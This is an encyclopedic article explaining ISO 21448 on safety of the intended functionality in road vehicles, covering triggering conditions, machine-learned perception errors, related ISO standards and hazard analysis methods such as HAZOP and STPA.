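# ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) and the limits of machine-learned perception in road vehicles

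## Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 21448 is an international safety standard for road vehicles that use sensors and software to perceive their surroundings and then brake or steer based on the result. It addresses the hazards that remain when every part works as designed. For example, a working camera can fail to pick out a pedestrian against a rising sun, and software without bugs can mistake a road sign for a car. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, replacing a shorter 2019 specification on the same subject with the same title.

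ISO (2022) defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies" of a driving function or its implementation. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A maker therefore has to argue that the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is small enough, not that it is zero. The introduction to the 2022 standard describes hazards of this kind as particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

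### Two standards, two kinds of hazard

The companion standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A chip can fail at random, or a programmer can make a mistake that is copied into every vehicle running the software. In both cases the vehicle departs from its specification. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 look for such departures and guard against them, but they assume that the specified behaviour is safe. ISO 21448 exists because a vehicle can also be hazardous when it behaves as specified.

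A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when the sensors report an imminent collision, might brake hard when the road ahead is clear. ISO's 2019 text sorts the possible causes into hardware failures, software errors and performance limitations. ISO 26262 covers the first two, while ISO 21448 covers the third, as when the recognition algorithm runs exactly as written but reports an obstacle that is not there. The effects on the road can be identical, according to the 2019 text.

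A single feature can involve both SOTIF hazards and hazards caused by faults. Designers may cap the force of automatic emergency braking so that a mistaken intervention does less damage. The 2019 text treats the cap as part of the intended behaviour, so engineers assess it under SOTIF, but they assess failures of the electronics that enforce it under other standards such as ISO 26262. ISO 26262 has engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to a hazardous event. The 2019 text does not do this for SOTIF hazards, although severity, exposure and controllability can still affect how much validation a maker does.

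The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges in the 2022 introduction that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but separates the two because they require different countermeasures. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) states that ISO 21448 covers incomplete requirements and technical limitations, which ISO 26262 generally does not.

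The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, cyberattacks, injuries that the technology causes directly (such as eye damage from a lidar beam), and deliberate abuse. ISO's draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives the example of abuse in which a driver attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to defeat the grip sensor. The standard does cover misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably expect, such as inattention.

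### From a weakness to an injury

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 traces harm back through a chain of causes that begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the specification, which may be incomplete, contributes to hazardous behaviour in some conditions. For example, a vehicle may be unable to process an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit with the same effect, such as a sensor with too short a range or a computer that is too slow.

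An insufficiency can remain in a vehicle for years without consequence until a triggering condition, a specific condition of a traffic scenario, activates it. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give the example of a cruise control whose radar has no defect but has too narrow a field of view for bends. The car follows traffic without trouble on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead late, so the car brakes late and hits it.

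The 2019 text used the term "triggering event" and illustrated it with an AEB system that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes. That example combined the cause and the reaction. The 2022 edition keeps the road sign example but separates the triggering condition, which is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, from the performance insufficiency, which is the inaccurate perception or classification. Engineers can therefore search for difficult circumstances and weak components separately, then check which circumstances expose which weaknesses.

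Activation leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, illustrate the rest of the chain with an object detector that finds too few obstacles. Bad weather or an object's unusual appearance makes the detector miss it. This error in one component contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, here a failure to brake. The failure to brake creates a hazard, a potential source of harm, because the car might hit something. On an empty road the hazard causes no harm, but if a stopped vehicle blocks the lane, the hazard and the scenario together make a hazardous event. Someone may still prevent the crash, for example the driver by braking or the vehicle ahead by moving off, but if nobody does, people come to harm.

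Hazardous behaviour can be an omission. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a truck with plates of ice on its roof. Sensors on the car behind can only partly observe the truck's load, which is a performance insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour is that the car therefore does not increase its following distance. If a plate then falls and the specified evasive manoeuvre is inadequate, there is also an insufficiency of specification.

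Putze and colleagues also found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency depend on it. The diagrams in the 2022 edition explain it through those same terms. They propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. In practice, that means vehicle behaviour that can cause injury, such as braking for no reason or not braking for a person.

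A detector that misses an obstacle in one frame, a single snapshot from a sensor, will usually find it in a later frame, and the vehicle makes up for the delay by braking slightly harder. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that the danger lies in patterns of errors, such as missing the obstacle for too much of the approach. A count of single-frame errors is therefore a poor measure of hazard unless one also knows how the errors cluster in time.

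### Sensing, planning and acting

The 2022 edition divides a driving function into sensing, planning and acting, and any of the three can have an insufficiency. Sensing turns raw signals into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a path and a speed, and acting carries out the plan through the brakes, steering and motor.

Even perfect perception would not remove every hazard. Conrad and Schildbach analysed a motorway planner on the assumption that its sensor input is correct. The planner calculates six seconds ahead. On a stretch of Autobahn without a speed limit, a car can travel too fast to stop within those six seconds. If a stationary queue begins just beyond the planning horizon and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it. They also found that the planner made no provision for the lane that German drivers open for ambulances in a traffic jam, which is a gap in the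 specification.

How much a weakness matters depends partly on what remains for the human. The usual scale of driving automation runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5:

- At level 1 the system shares the control of steering and speed with the driver.
- At level 2 the system controls both, but the driver must watch the road and step in.
- At level 3 the system also watches the road, and a user must be ready to take over.
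- At level 4 the system copes with its own failures and limits without a user's help.
- At level 5 it does so everywhere.

Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker specified the function. The 2019 text was intended for emergency systems and levels 1 and 2, and the 2022 edition extends to level 5.

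### What a learned detector puts out

Vehicles commonly use machine learning to find and classify objects, so nobody programs a description of a motorcycle. ISO's 2019 text outlines the training procedure. Engineers gather recordings from test tracks, simulation and ordinary roads, and people mark the cars, motorcycles and road edges in them. A training program then adjusts the detector's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to fit the marked examples. Engineers check the error rates on the training data and, if they are careful, on a second set collected and marked separately. The second check matters because a network may have learned a coincidence in the first set. If all the motorcycles in the training recordings appeared in sunshine, a low error rate on those recordings would not show how well the network detects motorcycles in rain.

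For each frame, the trained detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. To decide which objects the vehicle should react to, the designers choose a threshold $t$, and the software discards every detection whose score $s$ is below it. The resulting list can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a reported object that is not there, with $s \geq t$. A false negative is a real object that goes unreported, either because the detector produced no box for it or because $s < t$.

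Raising $t$ can only remove false positives and add false negatives; lowering it does the reverse. If some real pedestrians score lower than some shadows, no value of $t$ eliminates both errors, and the designers have to choose how many of each to accept. For AEB, this means trading unnecessary braking against failures to brake for a person. Only a better detector or a further source of information can reduce both kinds of error at once.

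Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured the possible downside of this trade-off. They studied detectors that find cars in the point clouds of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Several separately trained networks processed each frame, and one of the two uncertainty measures was one minus their average confidence, counting any network that detected nothing as zero. If four networks gave 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the average would be 0.6 and the uncertainty 0.4. That detection would reach the planner under an uncertainty limit of 0.5 but not under a stricter limit of 0.3. A detection counted as correct if its box and a marked car's box had an overlap of at least 0.5, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume.

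Patel and Jung chose thresholds that kept the share of wrong detections low in one condition and applied them unchanged in another, for example from near to far distance or from clear weather to rain. In the analysis that counted individual frames, the thresholds that still met the target after such a change also rejected most of the correct detections. Such a target can mislead on its own because a frame with no accepted detections counts as a frame with no wrong ones, so a detector that reports nothing meets the target perfectly.

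Later stages of processing also use thresholds. In the 2019 text's simplified model of automatic emergency braking (AEB), the car brakes only if three conditions hold: the estimated probability that an object exists exceeds one threshold, the estimated probability of hitting it exceeds another, and the time left before the collision is below a third. Adjusting any of these thresholds so that the car brakes more readily reduces missed interventions but increases needless ones.

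Confidence thresholds do not filter out errors made with high confidence. The 2019 text says designers should consider these errors in particular, since a system may ignore low-confidence values anyway. One of its examples is a street painting of a running child, made to slow drivers down, which can also fool a camera system. Filters against false positives cause errors too. In another example, an algorithm recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then rejects the detection because pedestrians do not move that fast. The proposed remedy is a second braking system whose sensing and processing are independent of the first.

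### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 defines a scenario as a sequence of traffic scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them. Both editions sort scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The 2019 text uses "safe" and "unsafe" where the 2022 edition uses "not hazardous" and "hazardous". ISO calls the scheme a mental model and suggests picturing the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios in it.

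Development should enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. Testing and analysis reveal unknown hazardous scenarios, which moves them from area 3 to area 2. Engineers then improve the function, or restrict where and how strongly it may act, until the scenarios are no longer hazardous and belong to area 1. A successful search therefore enlarges area 2 for a while, so a long list of known problems may simply result from a thorough search. Progress can also reverse. According to the 2019 text, unintended behaviour is expected to become more frequent again whenever developers add a feature, until they have dealt with the new errors.

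Areas 2 and 3 require different evidence. Engineers can test the known scenarios in area 2 directly and estimate how often they occur. For area 3, they have to argue about how large the area is without being able to list the scenarios in it, so under the 2019 text they need only shrink it as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". That text does not consider area 4 further.

### The drink can

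An annex to ISO's 2019 text applies the document's whole process to an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system. A radar measures the distance to whatever is in front, and the car brakes if a collision seems imminent. The hazard is emergency braking for no reason in heavy traffic, for instance on a suburban road, where the vehicle behind may run into the car. The driver of the braking car can do nothing about it, but the driver behind may be able to stop, depending on the gap.

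The engineers next look for triggering events. Manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans can all return a radar echo that the system might interpret as an obstacle. The engineers judge the risk unacceptable and limit how long or how strongly the function may brake. This makes the resulting crash milder or prevents it, although the false detection still occurs. The example does not mention that a car that brakes less also sheds less speed when the obstacle is real. In a separate AEB example in the same text, such limits allow the function to work only between 5 and 80 km/h and to reduce the car's speed by at most 50 km/h.

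The known cases then become tests in every new project, run on a track, in simulation or during long drives. In the example, the engineers eliminate all the known cases except one, in which the car still reacts to a moving drink can. They assume that a can very rarely moves about in front of a vehicle, so they accept the risk and leave the system unchanged. The scenario stays in area 2 (known and hazardous).

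A can might pass where a manhole cover would not because the 2019 text elsewhere sets two conditions for leaving a triggering event unaddressed. The probability of a hazardous event must be below the target, and no scenario may be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. A structure that makes AEB brake excessively every time fails the second condition even if it is rare across the whole fleet, because somebody may drive past it every morning. A rolling can would not be in the same driver's way every day. But the annex gives no figure for how often cans roll in front of cars, or for how often the resulting braking would cause a crash. Accepting the can therefore rests on a plausible guess, and a real safety argument would need data instead.

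The example prescribes a long test drive, representative of the market where the car will be sold, to address scenarios that nobody has thought of. The remaining risk should be no greater than that of comparable systems already on the road. A maker may shorten the drive by using results from earlier projects if it can justify applying them to the new car.

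## How the standard was written and why it covers machine learning

ISO first published its guidance on SOTIF on 9 January 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO can publish before its members have agreed on a full standard. It mainly addressed automation up to level 2, and ISO warned that more automated vehicles might need additional measures.

National standards bodies voted on a draft of the full standard between 20 January and 14 April 2021. The draft already covered driving automation up to level 5 and had a new clause on vehicles in service. ISO published the standard in June 2022 and began to withdraw the earlier specification at the end of that month.

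| | 2019 specification | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of main clauses | 29 | 57 |
| Pages of annexes | 24 | 121 |
| Automation levels | 1 and 2, higher levels with extra measures | 1 to 5 |
| What activates a weakness | Triggering event | Triggering condition |
| Technical limit of a component | Performance limitation | Performance insufficiency |
| Vehicles in service | No clause | Clause 13 |
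| Guidance on machine learning | Annex G, on off-line training | Annex D.2, on machine learning |

Most of the new pages contain advice. The main clauses doubled in length while the annexes grew fivefold, and all four annexes of ISO's 2022 edition are "informative", meaning a maker can comply with the standard without following them.

The committee also revised its explanation of how hazards arise. When a triggering condition activates a weakness in one component, ISO now calls the result an output insufficiency. This leads to hazardous behaviour only if it affects what the vehicle does. If a camera's detector misses a pedestrian but the car still brakes because the radar finds them, the detector has a "multiple-point" functional insufficiency, which is hazardous only in combination with a weakness elsewhere. In a car that relies on the camera alone, the same weakness would be "single-point",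 so whether a trained network is tolerable or dangerous can depend on the car it is used in.

The meaning of "functional insufficiency" also changed after the 2021 vote. The draft's definitions covered only weaknesses that lead to hazardous behaviour. The published standard also includes weaknesses that leave the vehicle unable to prevent foreseeable misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects. ISO gives the example of a car with a level 2 motorway assistant that follows a wrong path under one condition and a driver-monitoring camera that misses inattention under another. Harm occurs only if both conditions arise while the driver is not paying attention. The camera does not steer the car, so its weakness arguably fell outside the draft's definitions.

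ISO started work on a second edition on 14 October 2025, and on 3 July 2026 the project reached the stage at which ISO's working group begins to study a working draft. A vote like the one in 2021 is still some way off. The scope registered for the new edition repeats the 2022 scope word for word, including the automation levels and the exclusions, so it does not indicate what will change.

### Binding objectives and optional methods

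In the 2019 text, only the short list of objectives at the start of each of clauses 5 to 12 is binding. Everything else is guidance, including the tables of test methods. To claim compliance, a maker lists the objectives and argues that it has achieved them. ISO describes the methods as a non-exhaustive collection that developers can choose from, and allows equivalent substitutes.

The objectives are broad. Clause 7, for example, requires the maker to identify the events that can trigger potentially hazardous behaviour and to evaluate whether they are acceptable, but it does not specify how many events to find or how to find them. The guidance describes a simulation campaign for an image recognition algorithm but gives its length only as "X hours" and the number of scenarios as Y. Two makers could therefore both claim compliance, one after years of driving and the other mostly on the basis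 of simulation. An outsider can learn little about how well a car's perception works from a claim of compliance alone, and would need to read the argument and evidence behind it.

The 2022 edition keeps this general design. Each clause from 5 to 13 opens with objectives, and ISO added a list of "work products" at the end of each, the documents that the step should produce. These help a reviewer check that the step took place. The scope describes the document as "a general argument framework and guidance".

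ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The British Standards Institution warned in its copy of ISO's 2019 text that compliance cannot confer immunity from legal obligations. Legislators can still give an ISO text legal force by referring to it, and ISO told reviewers on the cover of its 2021 draft to bear in mind that national regulations might one day refer to it.

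### Clauses 5 to 13 in order

The annex that contains the drink can example also applies the 2019 process to a lane-keeping system. A video camera monitors the lane markings, and the system turns the steering wheel when the car drifts too close to the edge of its lane.

Clause 5 covers the specification. Engineers describe what the function is for, when it is active, how much control it has over the vehicle and what they assume about the driver and the road. They also list the known limits of every sensor and algorithm, with a countermeasure where one is needed. ISO gives the example of an automatic parking system in a car with a large item sticking out of the open boot. The countermeasure is to allow automatic parking only when the boot is closed. After every round of work, engineers add what they have learned to the specification.

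Clause 6 covers hazards and their consequences, but not yet their causes. In the lane-keeping example, the hazard is unwanted steering that sends the car into oncoming traffic or an obstacle. A driver who has come to rely on the system and let go of the wheel may be unable to take over in time. The engineers judge the risk unacceptable and set the criteria that the finished function must meet.

Some hazards arise from the way several vehicles interact. If a line of cars all use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, each one reacts slightly late to the one ahead. The delays can build up until one system can no longer brake hard enough and its driver has to intervene. ISO notes that drivers might well control this situation, but that engineers might still analyse it under SOTIF.

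**Clause 7** covers causes. Engineers can start from a known limit of a component and look for scenarios that would expose it, or start from road conditions and foreseeable misuse and look for component limits that would matter there. ISO suggests doing both in parallel. For lane keeping, one cause is lane markings that cross each other, as they can before a construction zone. Less obviously, a heavy woollen coat can affect the performance of ultrasonic sensors.

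**Clause 8** covers changes to the function. Engineers can improve the system, restrict it, hand control to the driver or make misuse less likely. If the afternoon sun dazzles the camera, the function may continue on radar and other sensors with less control over the car. If a snowstorm blocks every sensor, it has to prompt the driver to take over. The engineers in the lane-keeping example add a sensor that detects whether the driver is holding the wheel, and a warning for when the driver lets go. They then update the specification from Clause 5 and check again whether the risk is acceptable.

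Under Clause 9, engineers decide which tests and analyses will support the argument, and how the results will show that the targets are met, before they collect the evidence. Each time they release a new version, the guidance recommends that they repeat the test for every triggering event that has produced potentially hazardous behaviour, unless they can justify testing less. Retesting is especially useful for a learned detector. Retraining adjusts many of its parameters at once, so a network that improves in rain may get worse at something it used to do well.

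Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Engineers test the sensors, the decision algorithms and the actuators separately, and then the complete system in the vehicle. For lane keeping, they connect the real hands-off sensor to simulated signals on a test bench. They also check whether test subjects who get the warnings can control the car, for instance in a driving simulator.

Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. The methods in ISO's 2019 text include long drives, tests with whole fleets, comparison with existing systems and random inputs. For example, engineers can feed a camera system flipped images or images with altered patches, or add nonexistent objects to the radar signal. They have to justify the length of each test and explain why its inputs represent real traffic. The lane-keeping system goes on an endurance run through a catalogue of driving situations. Only deliberate tampering turns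 out to make it detect a hand on the wheel when there is none. The standard does not cover such tampering because it counts as abuse.

Clause 12 covers the decision on release. Reviewers check that the tests covered all the specified uses and that the function can reach a state without unreasonable risk when it needs to. If testing was sufficient and revealed no unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event, they can recommend "acceptance". If such behaviour did occur but the maker has evidence that the risk is still reasonable, they can recommend "conditional acceptance" and set a date by which the maker must show this. In all other cases, the recommendation is "rejection".

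The lane-keeping system passes because its residual risk is acceptable, although its perception has not improved. Crossing lines can still mislead the camera, and the safety argument depends on drivers holding the wheel and correcting the error. The example illustrates the steps well, but it is almost useless as a guide to how much evidence is enough, because ISO does not state how many test subjects took part or how long the endurance run was.

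Clause 13, which is new in the 2022 edition and about three pages long, applies once users have the function. ISO divides it into topics that the maker should observe and a process for evaluating and resolving the problems the maker finds. Such a clause is needed because engineers can argue under Clause 11 that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered, but some probably do, and customers will encounter them. The committee also changed the standard's scope to match, from guidance on measures to "achieve" SOTIF in the 2021 draft to guidance on measures to "achieve and maintain" it in the published version.

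### Why a missed pedestrian belongs here

Suppose a specification requires a detector to find at least 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test recordings, and the trained network finds 99.3%. It meets the requirement but still misses seven pedestrians in every thousand. If it misses one in front of the car, an engineer will find no departure from the specification, because the hardware worked and the program carried out exactly the calculations fixed by its training. ISO 26262 helps little here because it assumes the specified behaviour is safe.

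Engineers could not show that any detector meets a stricter requirement such as "detect every pedestrian", which every miss would breach. They also could not describe in terms of pixels what counts as a pedestrian, which is why people use machine learning for this task. Examples stand in for part of the specification, so anything the examples leave out is missing from it.

The 2019 text already treated learned perception in this way. Its introduction lists the inability to comprehend a situation correctly among the limitations that can make a fault-free system hazardous, and adds that this includes functions that use machine learning. In an annex on emergency braking, ISO names neural networks beside Bayesian estimators, statistical methods that engineers can design by hand. Performance limitations cause failures in both. The standard covers a detector, whether learned or hand-written, because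 the detector has to infer what is on the road from incomplete signals and can infer wrongly while working as designed. A hand-written radar algorithm that mistakes a drink can for an obstacle therefore falls under the standard too.

The boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 is less clear for the training process. Annex G of the 2019 text begins by stating that training can introduce "systematic faults", a term from ISO 26262. It then refers engineers to the part of ISO 26262 on software tools, which requires them to show that they can trust any tool whose errors could end up in the product. A training program is such a tool because its output becomes part of the car.

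Three different causes could make a network miss the same wheelchair user:

- A memory fault changes one of the stored weights while the car is driving. This is a hardware fault under ISO 26262.
- A bug in the labelling software shifts every marked box to the left, and the network learns the wrong positions. The rules for software tools in ISO 26262 apply.
- The training recordings contain hardly any wheelchair users. Every tool worked correctly, so this is a matter for ISO 21448.

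Careless image labelling does not fall clearly under either standard. For such cases ISO recommends a process failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through data collection, labelling and label checking step by step and identify how each could introduce bias. They consider, for instance, whether the recordings cover enough different vehicles, drivers, routes and driving conditions.

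The 2022 edition made the assignment explicit. Its overview of which standard covers which cause of hazards has a separate row for "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms", which lists only ISO 21448. ISO's 2021 draft had no such row. The row is logically redundant, because another row already assigns all functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448, but in practice it stops a maker from arguing that a neural network is just software and that ISO 26262 is therefore enough.

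ISO separates gaps in training data from programming mistakes because they need different countermeasures. For learned perception this is a good reason, though it does not settle whether the two are different kinds of thing. If the training recordings contain no wheelchair users, reviewing the code will not reveal it. Collecting more recordings could fill that gap but would not repair a faulty memory chip. The two standards are only useful together, because a maker that applies ISO 21448 to its detector still needs ISO 26262 for the computer that runs it.

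### What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 add

*AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, March 2023) listed three automotive texts on AI: Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, a planned specification called ISO/PAS 8800, and an annex of ISO/TS 5083, which was also in preparation. Only Annex D.2 had appeared by then. It took up about six pages in the 2021 draft.

ISO presented the ISO/PAS 8800 project to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, in September 2021 (ISO, 2021). GRVA noted a link with its own work on AI and agreed to receive updates at a later session. This exchange of information gave the specification no legal standing.

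ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is the finished version of ISO/PAS 8800. It extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It also applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover because such a unit does not need to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to the other standards.

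The largest practical addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a clause of about 16 pages on data, which covers a dataset from safety analysis and requirements through design, collection, verification and validation to maintenance. Annex G of the 2019 SOTIF text covered the entire training process in two pages. Engineers are meant to treat a dataset much as they would a safety-related component, with requirements that it can fail to meet. In the case of the missing wheelchair users, they would state in advance which kinds of road user the recordings must contain and then check that they do. Another clause covers operation, including when to retrain a network and how to validate and approve it again before it goes back into cars.

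ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for a particular project, meaning a structured case that leads from evidence to the claim that the AI component is safe enough. It sets no limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The maker and whoever reviews its argument must therefore still make the hardest judgement themselves, as they do under ISO 21448.

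ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole automated vehicle and the organisation around it. It replaced a technical report from 2020 and added objectives and requirements. Makers build a safety case in layers, starting from criteria for acceptable risk. They also have to consider things outside the driving system, such as user training, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO registered a revision on 1 December 2025, eight months after publication. The revision covers levels 3 and 4 and exempts systems already in operation or under development.

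The documents address different parts of the same problem, such as a robotaxi failing to see a pedestrian in heavy rain. Engineers use ISO 21448 to work out in which scenarios a missed pedestrian makes the vehicle behave hazardously and how much of that risk is acceptable. They use ISO/PAS 8800 to translate the result into requirements for the detector and its training data, and to gather evidence that the requirements are met. They use ISO/TS 5083 to combine this evidence with the rest of the safety case, including what happens when the vehicle stops by itself and firefighters arrive. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics throughout.

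Within the same ISO subcommittee, the working group on functional safety is responsible for ISO 21448, the group on AI for ISO/PAS 8800, and the group on driving automation for ISO/TS 5083. All three documents are under revision or due for it, as is ISO 26262, whose vocabulary part had reached the working draft stage by March 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 may change the most. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 registered the first two parts of a series of full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any type of AI, which later parts can refine for machine learning. The AI group has also been working on two technical reports since June 2026. One is on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could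 eventually supply some of the measurements that the present texts leave to the maker.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components separately, which preserves the division between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The registered scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors". If that wording is kept, engineers may no longer have to decide whether a careless label is a fault or an insufficiency to know which rules apply.

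## Safety analysis: finding weaknesses and the conditions that expose them

Engineers carry out the analysis in Clause 7 of ISO 21448 before they test anything, working from specifications, recordings and their own experience. They produce tables and diagrams showing which components might perform inadequately, under what conditions, and how the vehicle would then behave. These are the earliest evidence in a safety argument, and engineers use them to set many of the targets for later tests.

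### Two directions of search

One example is a car whose only forward sensor is a camera. A neural network finds pedestrians in the images, and a planner decides when to brake. The hazardous behaviour is failing to brake for a pedestrian in the car's lane.

Both searches in Clause 7 apply to this car. In one, engineers who know that the network needs contrast ask where a pedestrian would have too little of it, for instance in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge. In the other, they start with a condition such as a low sun and ask which component it would cause to fail. ISO's 2019 text gives headings for both searches. The sensor headings include weather, glare, poor reflection and interference from other vehicles. The algorithm headings include road infrastructure, the behaviour of other road users and unusual situations such as an accident site.

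Engineers who start from a component's limits need to know what they are, and the manual can be wrong. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) used a lidar whose manual gives a minimum working distance of one metre, and found significant artefacts at distances of up to 2.2 metres.

Engineers who start their analysis with driving conditions need a good list of them. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a database built partly on a taxonomy in Annex C of the full standard. It divides environmental conditions into weather and illumination, weather into rain, snow, fog and others, and each of these into light, medium and heavy. This level of detail makes it harder to miss a case. But an entry such as "heavy snow" does not identify which component will fail, so engineers still have to link the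 condition to a component.

### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) makes the search systematic. Engineers combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "where else" with every parameter of a system and ask what each combination could mean. An older HAZOP for cameras divides the scene and the sensor into locations, such as light sources, objects and the receiving optics, and gives each location its own parameters. For the example car, "more" combined with the intensity of a light source could mean that a pedestrian in direct light is overexposed in the image. "No" combined with an object's reflectance could mean that someone's clothes are so dark that the image shows neither texture nor shading.

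A lidar added as a backup may share the camera's weaknesses. To check this, Zendel and colleagues extended the camera study to lidar. Five experts produced 136 entries, each linked to an existing entry for stereo cameras. Zendel and colleagues call the entries "hazards", although most would be triggering conditions in ISO 21448's terms. For example, a bright light that overexposes an object for the camera can also saturate the lidar's receiver, and a very dark object can be invisible to both.

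They then looked for such joint failures in A2D2, a public dataset of driving recordings from Audi. Image classifiers checked about 41,000 frames and flagged 3,455 whose camera images seemed overexposed, underexposed or obscured by particles such as spray. People inspected the lidar data for each flagged frame.

| Problem in the camera image | Frames flagged | False alarms | Lidar unaffected | Lidar slightly degraded | Lidar strongly degraded |
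|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Overexposure seldom affected the lidar, but in many of the overexposed frames the sun was out of view and only bright sky was overexposed. Particles affected both sensors in 426 of the 623 genuine cases (68%), many of them involving spray on wet motorways. The recordings therefore confirm the shared weakness but do not show how often it would cause a crash, because the inspectors judged the quality of the data and not whether a detector would still have found the vehicle ahead.

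### Cause trees

A cause tree starts with the hazardous behaviour and branches down to its causes. In a tree for SOTIF, each branch ends in an insufficiency and a triggering condition, which must both be present, whereas the fault trees of functional safety typically end in broken parts. In the example car, "no braking" leads to "the network misses the pedestrian", which requires both a low sun and a network that is weak on overexposed images. If the car has a lidar as backup, the tree needs a second branch, because the lidar must also miss the pedestrian. Engineers look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that can produce the behaviour, to see where a countermeasure would help most.

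The 2022 edition illustrates such a tree with a car that brakes suddenly because it mistakes a low-hanging branch for an obstacle. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a dissertation written in collaboration with Volkswagen, points out that the tree only arranges triggering conditions that somebody has already found. The same is true of a worksheet in that edition, where engineers list each insufficiency with its triggering conditions, the resulting behaviour and the countermeasure. Both make the reasoning easy to trace but don't help much in finding triggering conditions.

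Trees are also easy to misuse once people put numbers in them. If $C$ means that the camera misses a pedestrian and $L$ that the lidar does, then

$$P(C \text{ and } L) = P(C)\,P(L \mid C).$$

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If the same spray obscures both sensors' views, so that the lidar misses two thirds of the pedestrians the camera misses, the rate rises to once in 1,500. The tree looks the same in either case, so the engineers need data like Zendel and colleagues' to choose between the two figures.

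They also need to know how common the spray is. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception, suggests using conditions from the camera HAZOP to sort all drives into groups that do not overlap, including one for ordinary conditions. The probability of a dangerous misperception $M$ is then the sum over all conditions $c_j$:

$$P(M) = \sum_j P(M \mid c_j)\,P(c_j).$$

Analysis identifies the conditions $c_j$, but their frequencies $P(c_j)$ must come from traffic and weather data, and the error rates $P(M \mid c_j)$ from tests. Without such data, engineers can only rank conditions roughly. Zhu uses three classes: everyday cases, cases reported in the media or by manufacturers, and hypothetical cases, such as a vehicle covered in foam in a car park.

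### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the vehicle as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Engineers list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands ("unsafe control actions") and describe "loss scenarios" that could lead to them. The guide words now apply to commands: not given, given wrongly, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. In the example car, one unsafe control action is the planner giving no braking command while a pedestrian is in the lane. In one loss scenario, the network omits the pedestrian from the list of objects it passes to the planner, and a low sun is a possible triggering condition.

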